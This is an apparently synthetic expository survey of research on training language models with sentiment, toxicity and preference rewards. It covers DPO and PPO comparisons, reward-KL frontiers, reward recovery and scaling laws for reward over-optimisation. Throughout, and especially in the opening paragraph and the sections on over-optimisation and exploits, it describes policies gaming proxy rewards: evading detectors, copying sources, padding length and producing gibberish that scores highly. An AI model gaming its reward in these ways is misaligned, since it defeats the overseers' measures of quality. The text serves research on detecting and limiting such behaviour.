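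Models trained against a detector can learn to evade it, so during training Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text. The policy can then change its reward only through what it writes. It could still learn to write false corrections that the probes score as correct. There was little sign of this after 360 training steps, but Gemini had both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so the grading could miss errors that Gemini and the probes share. The main protection against such errors is that the team checked samples of Gemini's labels by hand.

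## Sentiment and toxicity tasks as tests of alignment methods

The best-known sentiment-classifier experiment for comparing training methods is the film-review task in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which later papers have repeated with small changes. Other researchers use sentiment and toxicity rewards to study how training changes a model's internals, because they can check their findings against a known reward.

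### The IMDb sentiment task

The policy in the DPO experiment starts as GPT-2 large, fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. Each prompt is the first two to eight tokens of a real review, usually too short to reveal the reviewer's opinion. The starting model generates four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts, and a RoBERTa-large sentiment classifier scores them. The four continuations form six pairs, and in each pair the text with the higher probability of being positive is preferred.

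This gives 150,000 labelled pairs from 100,000 texts. These labels are less informative than 150,000 independent labels would be, because all six labels for a prompt follow from one ranking of four texts. Four texts can be ranked in only 24 ways, while six independent labels have 64 possible combinations.

DPO trains on the pairs directly. PPO needs a reward model, so the researchers trained one on the same pairs, starting from another copy of GPT-2 large. They also ran PPO with the classifier's own score as the reward. Those runs use no learned reward model, so any shortfall must come from PPO itself. The researchers also compared two simpler methods, one that only imitates the better text in each pair and another, unlikelihood training, that also lowers the probability of the worse text.

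### Reading a reward-KL frontier

The researchers plotted average reward against KL divergence from the reference model. Comparing only final rewards would be unfair, since a policy that moves further from the reference model can usually score higher. They made 22 training runs with different settings, including target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats for PPO and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO. Every 100 steps, they measured each policy's reward and KL divergence on test prompts, so each run contributed many points to the plot.

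A policy is on the frontier if no other policy has a higher reward at the same or a lower KL. Suppose one policy scores 0.80 at 3 nats, another scores 0.90 at 5 nats and a third scores 0.85 at 6 nats. The third is off the frontier because the second scores higher and stays closer to the reference model. The first two are on it, and the choice between them depends on how much change from the reference model the researcher will accept. One method clearly beats another when its frontier is higher at every KL.

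DPO beat PPO in this sense, even when PPO used the classifier's own score as its reward. The two methods pursue the same objective, so the gap reflects how well each one optimised it. This fits the earlier finding by Ziegler and colleagues that PPO was still well short of the best possible reward after two million samples. However, the DPO team tested only a standard PPO implementation and their own version, with normalised rewards and tuned settings, so another team might get better results from PPO.

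The plot compares the methods with one another and not with the best possible policy. A small calculation gives a rough idea of what that policy could do. Suppose half of the reference model's continuations of a prompt score 1 and the other half score 0. The optimal policy only shifts the balance between the two halves. If it writes positive text with probability q, its average reward is q and its KL divergence is

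q ln(2q) + (1 − q) ln(2(1 − q))

| Average reward | Smallest possible KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.19 nats |
| 0.90 | 0.37 nats |
| 0.99 | 0.64 nats |
| 1.00 | 0.69 nats |

A policy can therefore get the maximum reward at 0.69 nats by never writing anything from the negative half. Even PPO's lowest target was more than four times that. Real scores are less clear-cut, and some openings require more. If only one continuation in ten is positive, the maximum reward requires ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Assuming that half are positive is still reasonable on average, since GPT-2 had a mean sentiment score of 0.489 before fine-tuning in the experiments by Ramamurthy and colleagues, though their prompts were longer.

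A high reward on this task requires little change to the model, and much of the KL divergence in a typical run is unnecessary. The frontier between reward and KL divergence mainly measures how much a method alters the text beyond what is needed to raise the score.

### What "ground truth" means here

*Direct Preference Optimization* uses the same classifier to label the pairs and to grade the trained policies, and it treats the classifier's scores as the ground truth. The researchers used larger models than usual because the default ones wrote poor text and gave rewards that they found "somewhat inaccurate". They must have judged those rewards against their own reading of the reviews, so they did not fully treat the scores as ground truth. The larger classifier was probably better, but it still makes mistakes, with a reported accuracy of about 93 percent on human writing.

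The classifier's errors matter when the reward is used as a measure of sentiment, but they don't affect a comparison of how efficiently two methods raise the score. If one method scores 0.97 and another 0.93 at the same KL, the difference could come from negative reviews that the classifier scores as positive. The human study in *Direct Preference Optimization* covered summaries, so it can't show whether this happens with film reviews.

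The risk is smaller when the policy stays close to the reference model. In the calculation above, the policy with a perfect reward only doubles the probability of each text in the positive half. If 3 percent of the reference model's texts were negative reviews that the classifier scored as 1, they would make up 6 percent of that policy's output. At a KL of 10 nats, a policy could produce almost nothing but such reviews. Low-KL results, on the left-hand side of a frontier plot, are therefore better evidence about sentiment than high-KL results.

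### How the task spread

Several teams adopted the task to test changes to DPO. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, looked at how far DPO moves the model's next-word probabilities at each position in a text. They found that the probabilities drifted from the reference model faster on the worse texts than on the better ones. Their loss adds a term that narrows this gap:

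L = −E[log sigmoid(u − αδ)]

Here u is the quantity inside the sigmoid in the ordinary DPO loss, and δ is β times the difference in drift between the worse and the better text. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. The first version of the method tended to increase the drift on the better text, so in a second version only the drift on the worse text directly affects the updates. Large values of α made the reward harder to raise.

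Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, restore some of the information that DPO loses when it reduces two scores to a winner and a loser. Their loss requires the policy to favour the better text by a margin that depends on the difference in reward, d:

L = −E[log sigmoid(u − log d)]

At the start of training u is zero, so a pair has a weight of d/(1 + d) in the first update. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Amini and colleagues use the probability of positive sentiment as the reward and add 1 if the classifier labels the text positive. Some examples show the effect:

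| Probabilities of being positive | Difference in reward | Weight in the first update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 and 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.66 |

Pairs of equally positive texts have almost no influence on training, which seems sensible. More oddly, the added 1 makes two nearly identical texts with scores on either side of 0.5 count for more than a glowing review paired with a lukewarm one.

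DiscoPOP, also from 2024, is a loss function that GPT-4 wrote during an automated search. GPT-4 proposed code for new losses and received a score for each, based on the resulting model's performance on a chat benchmark. DiscoPOP blends DPO's loss with an exponential one, and the film-review task tested whether it worked on a new task. SparsePO learns how much weight to give each token. Early in its training on film reviews, it ignored about 80 percent of tokens when computing the reward, and in one example it gave most weight to the phrase "watch it again".

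*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the assumed form of the reward is wrong. Its method, VRPO, uses a second preference model to correct for chance differences in which pairs were labelled. If the second model predicts an average loss of 0.60 on the labelled pairs but 0.65 on fresh pairs from the reference model, the labelled pairs were slightly too easy, so the method adds 0.05 to the measured loss. The correction averages zero over many datasets, but it makes the loss estimate vary less from one dataset to the next.

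| Method | Policy | Classifier | Main result on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level DPO (Zeng and colleagues) | GPT-2 large | RoBERTa-large | Higher reward than DPO at the same KL |
| DPO with an offset (Amini and colleagues) | GPT-2 large | DistilBERT | 66 to 100 percent of frontier points, depending on the number of pairs |
| DiscoPOP | GPT-2 | RoBERTa-large | Higher reward and lower KL than DPO for β from 0.025 to 0.1 |
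| SparsePO | GPT-2 large | RoBERTa-large | Higher rewards than DPO, over a wider range of KL |
| VRPO (Ye and colleagues) | A model trained on IMDb reviews | RoBERTa-large | Higher reward than DPO at similar or lower KL |

Every method in the table beat DPO in a comparison run by the method's own inventors, who had considerable freedom in choosing the settings. Zeng and colleagues ran DPO only with β = 0.1. Ye and colleagues found that DPO hardly moved away from the reference model at that value, so they also tried 0.05 and 0.02. A comparison at a single β can therefore understate DPO's performance.

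The rankings are also not very stable. Zeng and colleagues found that the second version of token-level DPO had a better frontier than the first. In the SparsePO experiment, which used the same starting model and classifier, the second version moved slightly further from the reference model than the first without reaching higher rewards. That experiment covered values of β from 0.01 to 20, which may explain the difference.

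Amini and colleagues report the share of frontier points that each method produced. Their own method produced all of them with 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, and 66 percent with 7,500. This measure doesn't show how far apart the methods are, and it can be based on very few points, since 66 percent is roughly two out of three. They describe their classifier as state of the art, but it is the DistilBERT model from the TRL library's example code, probably one of the defaults that the DPO team had replaced.

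The best setting tested reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL of 0.4 nats. If half of the starting model's reviews were positive and the KL covers whole reviews, the best possible policy would reach the same reward at about 0.19 nats. So there may be room for improvement even on this simple task, although the excess KL is small in absolute terms.

Researchers were still testing methods this way in 2026, often with a different attribute. *IDRF* rewards one-star clothing reviews, and Hu et al. and Liu et al. test their training methods against a toxicity classifier's score.

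### What a win on the task shows

The film-review task removes most of the difficulties of learning from people, because the researcher knows the reward exactly, the labels usually contain no noise, and the texts are short. In the DiscoPOP runs, for instance, they stopped after 60 tokens. Under these conditions, a win shows that a method can raise a known score without changing the model more than necessary.

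Knowing the reward also lets researchers find out why a method falls short. Ye and colleagues compared the preference probabilities implied by a DPO policy with the true ones and found that they differed substantially. They also tested their own method with a wrong reference model, a wrong second preference model, or both. The average reward was about 0.95 with both correct, between 0.80 and 0.95 with one wrong, and below 0.80 with both wrong.

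Ye and colleagues chose the preferred text in each pair at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, rather than always preferring the text with the higher reward. The amount of noise this adds to the labels depends on the scale of the reward. In a public set of film-review pairs used to test DiscoPOP, the two texts differ by 3.86 in log odds on average, and a pair with that difference would get the wrong label 2 percent of the time. If the reward is a probability between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is 1, and even the clearest pair would get the wrong label 27 percent of the time. Two experiments with the same texts and the same classifier can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

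The amount of data can matter as much as the method. Amini and colleagues also ran a toxicity task, in which the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo continued prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced the toxicity score, while DPO with an offset cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came much closer, and the offset method's share of the frontier fell to 57 percent. Testing only one of these sizes would have given a misleading picture of the gap between the methods.

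Tests on short, simple texts can also miss serious faults in a training method. The DPO team included unlikelihood training in the film-review comparison but left it out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments because it produced mostly meaningless text there, including a summary of a forum post that consists almost entirely of the word "when".

A failure on the task is often more informative than a success, since the conditions are so favourable. DiscoPOP had trouble at extreme values of β. At 0.01 it got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, with an average reward of about 0.15, and at 2.5 and above training broke down completely. The search that produced it used only β = 0.05, so these runs revealed a weakness the chat benchmark had missed.

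### Looking for the reward inside a model

A known reward also helps researchers study what a model has learned. Marks and colleagues asked whether training on a reward leaves a record of it in the model's activations. VADER, the word list behind their sentiment reward, scores "great" at 3.1 and "award" at 2.5. If a model had learned the reward in detail, its activations should reflect even differences this small.

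One study trained three small models with PPO, then trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the five layers in each model whose parameters had changed most. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs activations as a combination of a few features, which are usually easier to interpret than the raw activations.

Marks and colleagues next used groups of three sentences that differ in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" to estimate how positively the model represents "great". For "awful", they made the distance negative. They then trained a linear probe to predict these values from the activations and compared its predictions with the word list.

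The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The last column of the table comes from a separate test. GPT-4 described the features and picked out those related to the task. The researchers then set these features to zero and measured the reward again.

| Model | Kendall's tau | Word pairs in the right order | p-value | Average reward, before and after removing features |
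|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 52% | 0.26 | 2.07 → 1.96 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 55% | 0.014 | 1.95 → 1.69 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 51% | 0.48 | 1.43 → 1.43 |

Marks and colleagues describe the correlation for Pythia-160m as high. It is statistically significant, but the probe ordered 55 percent of word pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probe was much better at telling positive words from negative ones, giving the correct sign to 76 to 82 percent of positive words and 84 to 92 percent of negative words. It still made some surprising mistakes, such as giving "precious" a value of −0.81 in GPT-Neo when its value in the word list is 2.7.

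They suggest that the models never learned the fine detail of the reward, and point out that predictions were better for words the models wrote more often. A simple probe on five layers may also have been too weak to find the detail. The experiment can't easily separate these explanations.

It is also unclear how much of the signal came from reward training. The study's baseline is a probe with random weights, which tests whether the probe learned anything. A language model learns the difference between "great" and "awful" from ordinary text, so a more useful baseline would be the same probe on the model before PPO.

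The same problem affects their most impressive results. They also trained models with DPO on pairs that favoured the more toxic reply, and on pairs that favoured helpful and harmless replies. Probes on these models reached at least 99.8 percent accuracy, but the probes only had to separate harmful from harmless versions of a text. A probe can do this by recognising toxic language, whatever the reward was.

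Removing the features is a more direct test, because it changes the model's behaviour. The average reward fell by 13 percent for Pythia-160m, 5 percent for Pythia-70m and not at all for GPT-Neo. The chosen features therefore seem to contribute to the learned behaviour in two of the three models, though most of it survived without them. Marks and colleagues caution that sparse autoencoders can produce features that the model doesn't use, and that their method doesn't explain how the features lead to a higher reward.

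### Recovering a toxicity reward from a trained model

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the reward used to train a model. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour on the assumption that the behaviour maximises it. An auditor might use such a method on a model whose developer hasn't published the reward.

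If training with a KL penalty reached its optimum, an auditor could use the formula behind DPO to calculate the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, from only the original and fine-tuned models and β. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the result would also reflect the training algorithm's shortcomings.

Joselowitz and colleagues instead fitted a new reward to the models' outputs. They first trained a toxicity classifier, then used PPO to train two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce text with lower toxicity scores. For each prompt, they paired a non-toxic output from the trained model with a toxic output from the original one. The recovered reward is a weighted sum of the original model's internal activations for a text. Training adjusts the weights so that the non-toxic output scores higher, and pairs in which the toxic output scores higher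 count double.

They started with a simple demonstration on 500 sentences of the form "The … is …", half of them ending in a toxic adjective. The recovered reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, so it classified about 80 percent of the sentences correctly. Its Kendall's tau with the true reward was 0.40. Precision was still 0.64 when there were no toxic examples to learn from. Adding more toxic examples improved the results, while adding more non-toxic ones made them slightly worse, perhaps because the non-toxic examples were too similar to one another.

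In the main experiment, the reward recovered from the 70-million-parameter model classified toxic text with 84.2 percent accuracy, and the one from the larger model with 88.5 percent. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85 percent, which doesn't match the second figure. When Joselowitz and colleagues trained new models on the recovered rewards, toxicity benchmark results were comparable to or better than those from the original training.

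The paper also reports that the recovered rewards classified text slightly more accurately than the original reward. They are therefore useful toxicity classifiers but imperfect copies, since a perfect copy would make the same mistakes as the original. The training pairs make this problem worse because each contains one toxic and one non-toxic output, so any good toxicity detector fits the data, whether or not it resembles the reward that trained the model.

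Some features of a reward can't be recovered from behaviour. If a trained model never writes insults, its outputs are the same whether the reward for an insult was −1 or −10. Joselowitz and colleagues call this problem non-identifiability and discuss it as one of the main limits of the approach.

The errors in a reward are usually the most important thing for an auditor to find. A stricter experiment would train a policy on a toxicity reward with a deliberate flaw, such as a penalty for the word "gay", and check whether the recovered reward has the same flaw. Later work by Beigi and colleagues takes a step in this direction by comparing the features of a recovered reward with known examples of exploits.

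## Whether the results hold for reward models trained on preferences

Preference-trained reward models are still used for tasks where no program can check the answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists three current sources of reward: a program that verifies the reply, a language model that grades it against a list of criteria, and a preference-trained reward model. It uses the third for open-ended tasks. Most of the experiments described so far used a sentiment or toxicity classifier, so their results apply to RLHF only to the extent that these classifiers and preference-trained reward models behave alike when used to train a language model.

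### Four differences that could matter

Classifiers are usually trained on labelled text that people wrote, such as product reviews. Preference reward models are trained on labellers' choices between the language model's own outputs, which resemble the text the reward model will score at the start of fine-tuning. This should prevent some errors while the policy stays close to the reference model, but it gives little protection once the policy writes very different text.

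A preference model also covers more than one attribute, so it could penalise stock praise unrelated to the prompt. But it has to learn many qualities from a limited number of choices by labellers, and it learns any shortcuts they take.

Narrow classifiers and preference models often use different networks too. Ziegler and colleagues' review classifier was a separate network with six layers. Their preference model started as a copy of the policy's base, a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with 36 layers, plus a new final layer that outputs the score. They also tried using one network as both policy and reward model, hoping this would make the reward model harder to exploit. This failed because they had at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward but two million training samples for the policy, so keeping the reward part up to date would have meant training on the same labels many times and overfitting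 to them.

Finally, researchers usually freeze a classifier but can retrain a preference model on new choices. These four differences tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one explains a given result.

### A direct comparison on sentiment

Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy on human choices and another on the review classifier, then asked people which continuation of a book excerpt they preferred. Each comparison covered 1,024 excerpts, and the majority of three raters decided each one. The figures below come from the results tables, which differ slightly from the paper's text.

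| Comparison | Positive sentiment | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 human choices vs no fine-tuning | 88% to 12% | 86% to 14% |
| 5,000 human choices vs review classifier | 77% to 23% | not tested |
| 5,000 vs 20,000 human choices | 48% to 52% | 47% to 53% |
| Labels collected before vs during training | 50% to 50% | 48% to 52% |

With 1,024 excerpts, the sampling error on the 77 percent is about 1.3 points. The larger uncertainty is how much the result would change if the team repeated the training runs, and they had no estimate of that.

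The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Labellers had instructions to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative even if its attitude was positive. Amazon star ratings reflect none of these criteria. The raters came from the same labelling company as the people who supplied the training choices, and Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows only that the policy fits these labellers. The result is good evidence that the review classifier was a poor substitute for them, but much weaker evidence about which kind of scorer is harder to exploit.

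The small number of labels also suggests that the task was simple. Labellers judged a single quality, so the preference model was close to a narrow classifier with better-matched labels. Results from classifiers should transfer most easily to preference tasks this simple.

### Summaries that copy their source

For the broader task of summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 human choices to train policies that summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Some policies started from ordinary GPT-2, and others from a GPT-2 first trained to imitate human-written summaries. The researchers themselves checked 30 summaries of each kind for statements that the source didn't support.

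| Training | Whole sentences copied, Reddit / news | Accurate summaries out of 30, Reddit / news |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 6 / 6 |
| Imitation only | not reported | 8 / 19 |
| Preferences only | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 |
| Imitation, then preferences | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 |

Copying made it easy to be accurate, while the policies that paraphrased often made false statements by swapping names or joining sentences. The policies that copied also did so selectively. 28 percent of summaries of Reddit posts began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2 percent did when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". But GPT-2 already skipped such openings before any preference training, so the reward model may have learned little more than to reward copying.

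Raters preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. But they slightly preferred the source's first three sentences to the policy's summaries, by 55 to 45 percent on Reddit and 60 to 40 percent on news. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, which hurried labellers could use as a quick check for accuracy.

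This failure has no close equivalent in the sentiment experiments. The reward model learned what the labellers chose, which differed from what the researchers wanted. Retraining on more of the same choices would only reinforce the copying.

Raters preferred the summaries when fresh labels were collected during training, but fresh labels did not improve the sentiment continuations. On Reddit, fresh labels won 64 percent to 36. That advantage could be partly due to chance differences between runs, because more data also appeared to hurt on Reddit, where the policy trained on 60,000 choices lost to the one trained on 30,000, 40 percent to 60.

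### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can train against a preference model before its text gets worse. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these labels. They then trained a policy on a proxy's score and graded the policy with the gold model.

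They tested PPO without a KL penalty, and also best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so even n = 60,000 reaches only about 10 nats. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The score starts at zero, and the constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how strongly it later bends down. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at log d = a/b − 1 for reinforcement learning. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, reinforcement learning peaks at a gold score of 1.79 at about 20 nats. By 148 nats the gold score is back to zero, although the proxy score has kept rising.

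Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. This is a stronger test than fitting a curve afterwards. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they withstood more training. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many labels helped, but repeating the same labels four times didn't. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and both peaked at almost the same KL.

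The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so its effect on quality was like that of stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

They also used a simple model to work out why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Choosing texts with high scores then delivers only part of the apparent gain:

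real share of the gain = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has a third of the variance of the true quality, 75 percent of the gain in score is a gain in true quality. True quality keeps rising with the score however strong the selection is, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall in true quality. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from the policy moving away from the texts the proxy was trained on. That also explains the gibberish that the review classifier scored highly.

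For repeated rounds of labelling, they extend the formula by assuming that each of k rounds covers a distance d/k with the same constants. Adding up the rounds gives

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Retraining therefore adds b d log k to the final score. The gain is largest where over-optimisation is strongest, which fits Ziegler and colleagues' finding that retraining helped with summaries but not with sentiment. But the formula was derived without being tested, and it must fail for large k because it predicts unlimited improvement.

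### Later tests of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence), fitted about as well. It is therefore fairly well established that methods like DPO can train past their peak, though the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

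Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the amount of preference data limits the gain. They prove that if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then a policy trained on M comparisons and allowed a KL divergence of K can gain at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant. The policy has no information about replies outside the comparisons, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of N normal draws grows only as the square root of log N.

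In practice, the KL limit should grow with log(pM). With 5,000 comparisons and p = 1, log(pM) is about 8.5 nats, close to the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed their sentiment policy. The agreement is partly luck, because their labellers chose among four texts and nobody knows p for real prompts.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, a curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, and a straight line in M explained only 57.1 percent. The first two fits are too close to tell which curve is better for that proxy. Under either curve, extra data brings small returns. If the gain were exactly proportional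 to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40 percent.

The pattern persisted when a third of the labels were made to disagree with the gold model. But the experiments only selected or reweighted existing samples, with best-of-n reaching at most about 8 nats. They trained no policy and used no human labels.

### Whether classifier rewards follow the same curve

None of these studies used a narrow classifier as the proxy. In the closest experiment, the simulated sentiment task, the review classifier in effect served as the gold scorer, and a reward model trained on its choices served as the proxy. The proxy worked nearly as well as the classifier, so the damage from over-optimisation was still small at 8 nats.

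The early part of the curve should look similar for any bounded reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gain at a KL divergence of K cannot exceed √(K/2), which is the limit above with σ set to one half. In the earlier film-review example, where half of the reference model's texts score 1 and the rest score 0, the best policy gains 0.30 at a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, close to the limit of 0.31.

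After that, the curves diverge. The film-review policy reaches the maximum score at 0.69 nats and can't gain by moving further, while the proxy scores in Gao et al. kept rising with √KL. A classifier's probability therefore puts less pressure on the policy to find further exploits. Log odds have no such ceiling and should behave more like a preference model's score.

Ramamurthy and colleagues had people rate film reviews written by language models. The ratings show a partial decline because the policy trained without a KL penalty wrote more positive but less coherent text. Its sentiment had not passed its peak, though its overall quality may have. Two policies are too few to fit a curve, which would require human ratings of both sentiment and coherence at many KL distances.

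### DPO and PPO on harder tasks

On film reviews, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL value. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO did better than DPO on two dialogue datasets and two collections of programming problems. The dialogue rewards came from human preferences, while test cases gave nearly perfect rewards for the programs. They also tested iterative DPO, which samples new replies, labels them with a reward model or test cases, and trains again.

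| Task and measure | Starting model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF dialogue, safe replies | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF dialogue, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContest, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

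GPT-4 also preferred PPO's HH-RLHF replies to DPO's in 42 percent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 percent, with the rest tied. The claim in the paper's summary that PPO surpassed the other methods in all cases is slightly too strong. Iterative DPO had a marginally higher share of safe replies than PPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on APPS after PPO than before.

One likely reason for the reversal is the source of the training pairs. The film-review pairs were sampled from the reference model itself, so DPO trained on the kind of text the model already produced. The SafeRLHF pairs came from a dataset that didn't match the starting model. When Xu and colleagues started from a model trained on general instructions, only 55.4 percent of its replies were safe after DPO. First training the model to imitate the dataset's safe replies raised this to 71.8 percent. Removing pairs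 in which both replies were unsafe raised it to 80.8 percent. Also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8 percent but made the replies much less helpful.

A small example from the same paper shows how DPO can go wrong on texts outside its data. The reference model writes text A half the time, text B half the time and text C never. The data contain one comparison, in which A beats B. The DPO loss is then log(1 + (π(B)/π(A))^β), which reaches its minimum whenever B has zero probability. A policy that writes A 10 percent of the time and C 90 percent of the time therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody judged C. PPO avoids this policy because the KL penalty on C would be infinite. Real language models give every text some probability, so in practice the penalty is large but finite.

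PPO's lead also depended on tuning. A basic version with small batches solved 18.0 percent of the introductory APPS problems. Normalising the advantages (estimates of how much better each choice was than expected) raised this to 38.1 percent. Larger batches then raised it to 42.3 percent, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4 percent. If only the basic version had been tested, iterative DPO would have looked far better than PPO.

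### Rankings across tasks

Several papers tested the same methods on film reviews and on preference tasks. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (Byun and Perrault, 2024) adds a term to PPO's loss that makes PPO less sensitive to noisy rewards. *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) weights each token by an amount learned during training. The last two rows of the table combine results from different teams, so they are weaker comparisons.

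| Methods | Film-review sentiment | Preference task | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric PPO vs PPO (Byun and Perrault) | 0.92 vs 0.89 | Reddit summaries, reward 6.13 vs 5.94 | Yes |
| PPO with vs without normalised advantages (Byun and Perrault) | 0.89 vs 0.77 | Reddit summaries, reward 5.94 vs 6.06 | No |
| DiscoPOP vs DPO | DiscoPOP ahead at low β | Chat, 13.2% vs 11.2% wins; summaries, 87.6% vs 88.3% wins | Yes for chat, level on summaries |
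| Token-level DPO vs DPO (Zeng and colleagues) | Token-level DPO ahead | Dialogue, better balance of quality and variety | Yes |
| SparsePO vs DPO (Christopoulou and colleagues) | SparsePO ahead | More preferred replies, by the paper's own summary | Yes |
| DPO vs PPO (two teams) | DPO ahead | Dialogue, PPO ahead | No |
| RRHF vs PPO (two teams) | 0.64 vs 0.60, with KL penalty | HH-RLHF, 0.523 vs 0.718 | No |

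The ranking of methods mostly held when a method's inventors ran both comparisons. This is some evidence that results on film reviews predict results elsewhere, but inventors may also favour their own method on every task. DPO and RRHF beat PPO on film reviews in their inventors' papers, but lost to it on dialogue when Xu and colleagues, who had tuned PPO carefully, ran the comparison. The remaining reversal concerns normalised advantages, a common PPO setting that Byun and Perrault did not invent.

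Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The reversal for normalised advantages is 0.12 points, with a stated uncertainty of 0.08 on one of the two figures. DiscoPOP's lead on chat is about 1.4 standard errors.

Rankings also change from one preference task to another. Film-review results may predict summarisation results poorly, and chat results apparently don't predict them much better. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* tested another machine-written loss, AQFL, which won 13.6 percent of chat comparisons against GPT-4, compared with 11.2 percent for DPO. On summaries, AQFL beat the human-preferred text 85.0 percent of the time, while DPO did so 88.3 percent of the time.

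### Different exploits from similar causes

The best-documented way to exploit a preference model is to write longer answers. Gao and colleagues mention policies that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They suggest that if longer answers are consistently better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In 2025 experiments by Fu and colleagues, answers more than doubled in length under an unmodified reward, while their win rate fell almost to zero.

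DPO has the same weakness, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models, and models held to a smaller KL divergence, relied more on response length. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The policy presumably satisfied the objective in other ways.

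Length and stock praise have a similar origin, since in the training data long answers tend to be better and "highly recommended" tends to appear in positive reviews. A policy can produce long answers or stock praise on any topic.

Preference models can also give odd texts high scores, as the review classifier did with strings of unconnected words. Byun and Perrault found that a reward model for Reddit summaries gave one empty summary 6.66, above their best policy's average of 6.13, and another only 3.14. They treat the gap between the two as an error, but the summaries belonged to different posts. Training on preferences compares only replies to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine the general level of scores for each prompt. A better test would score an empty summary and a real one for the same post.

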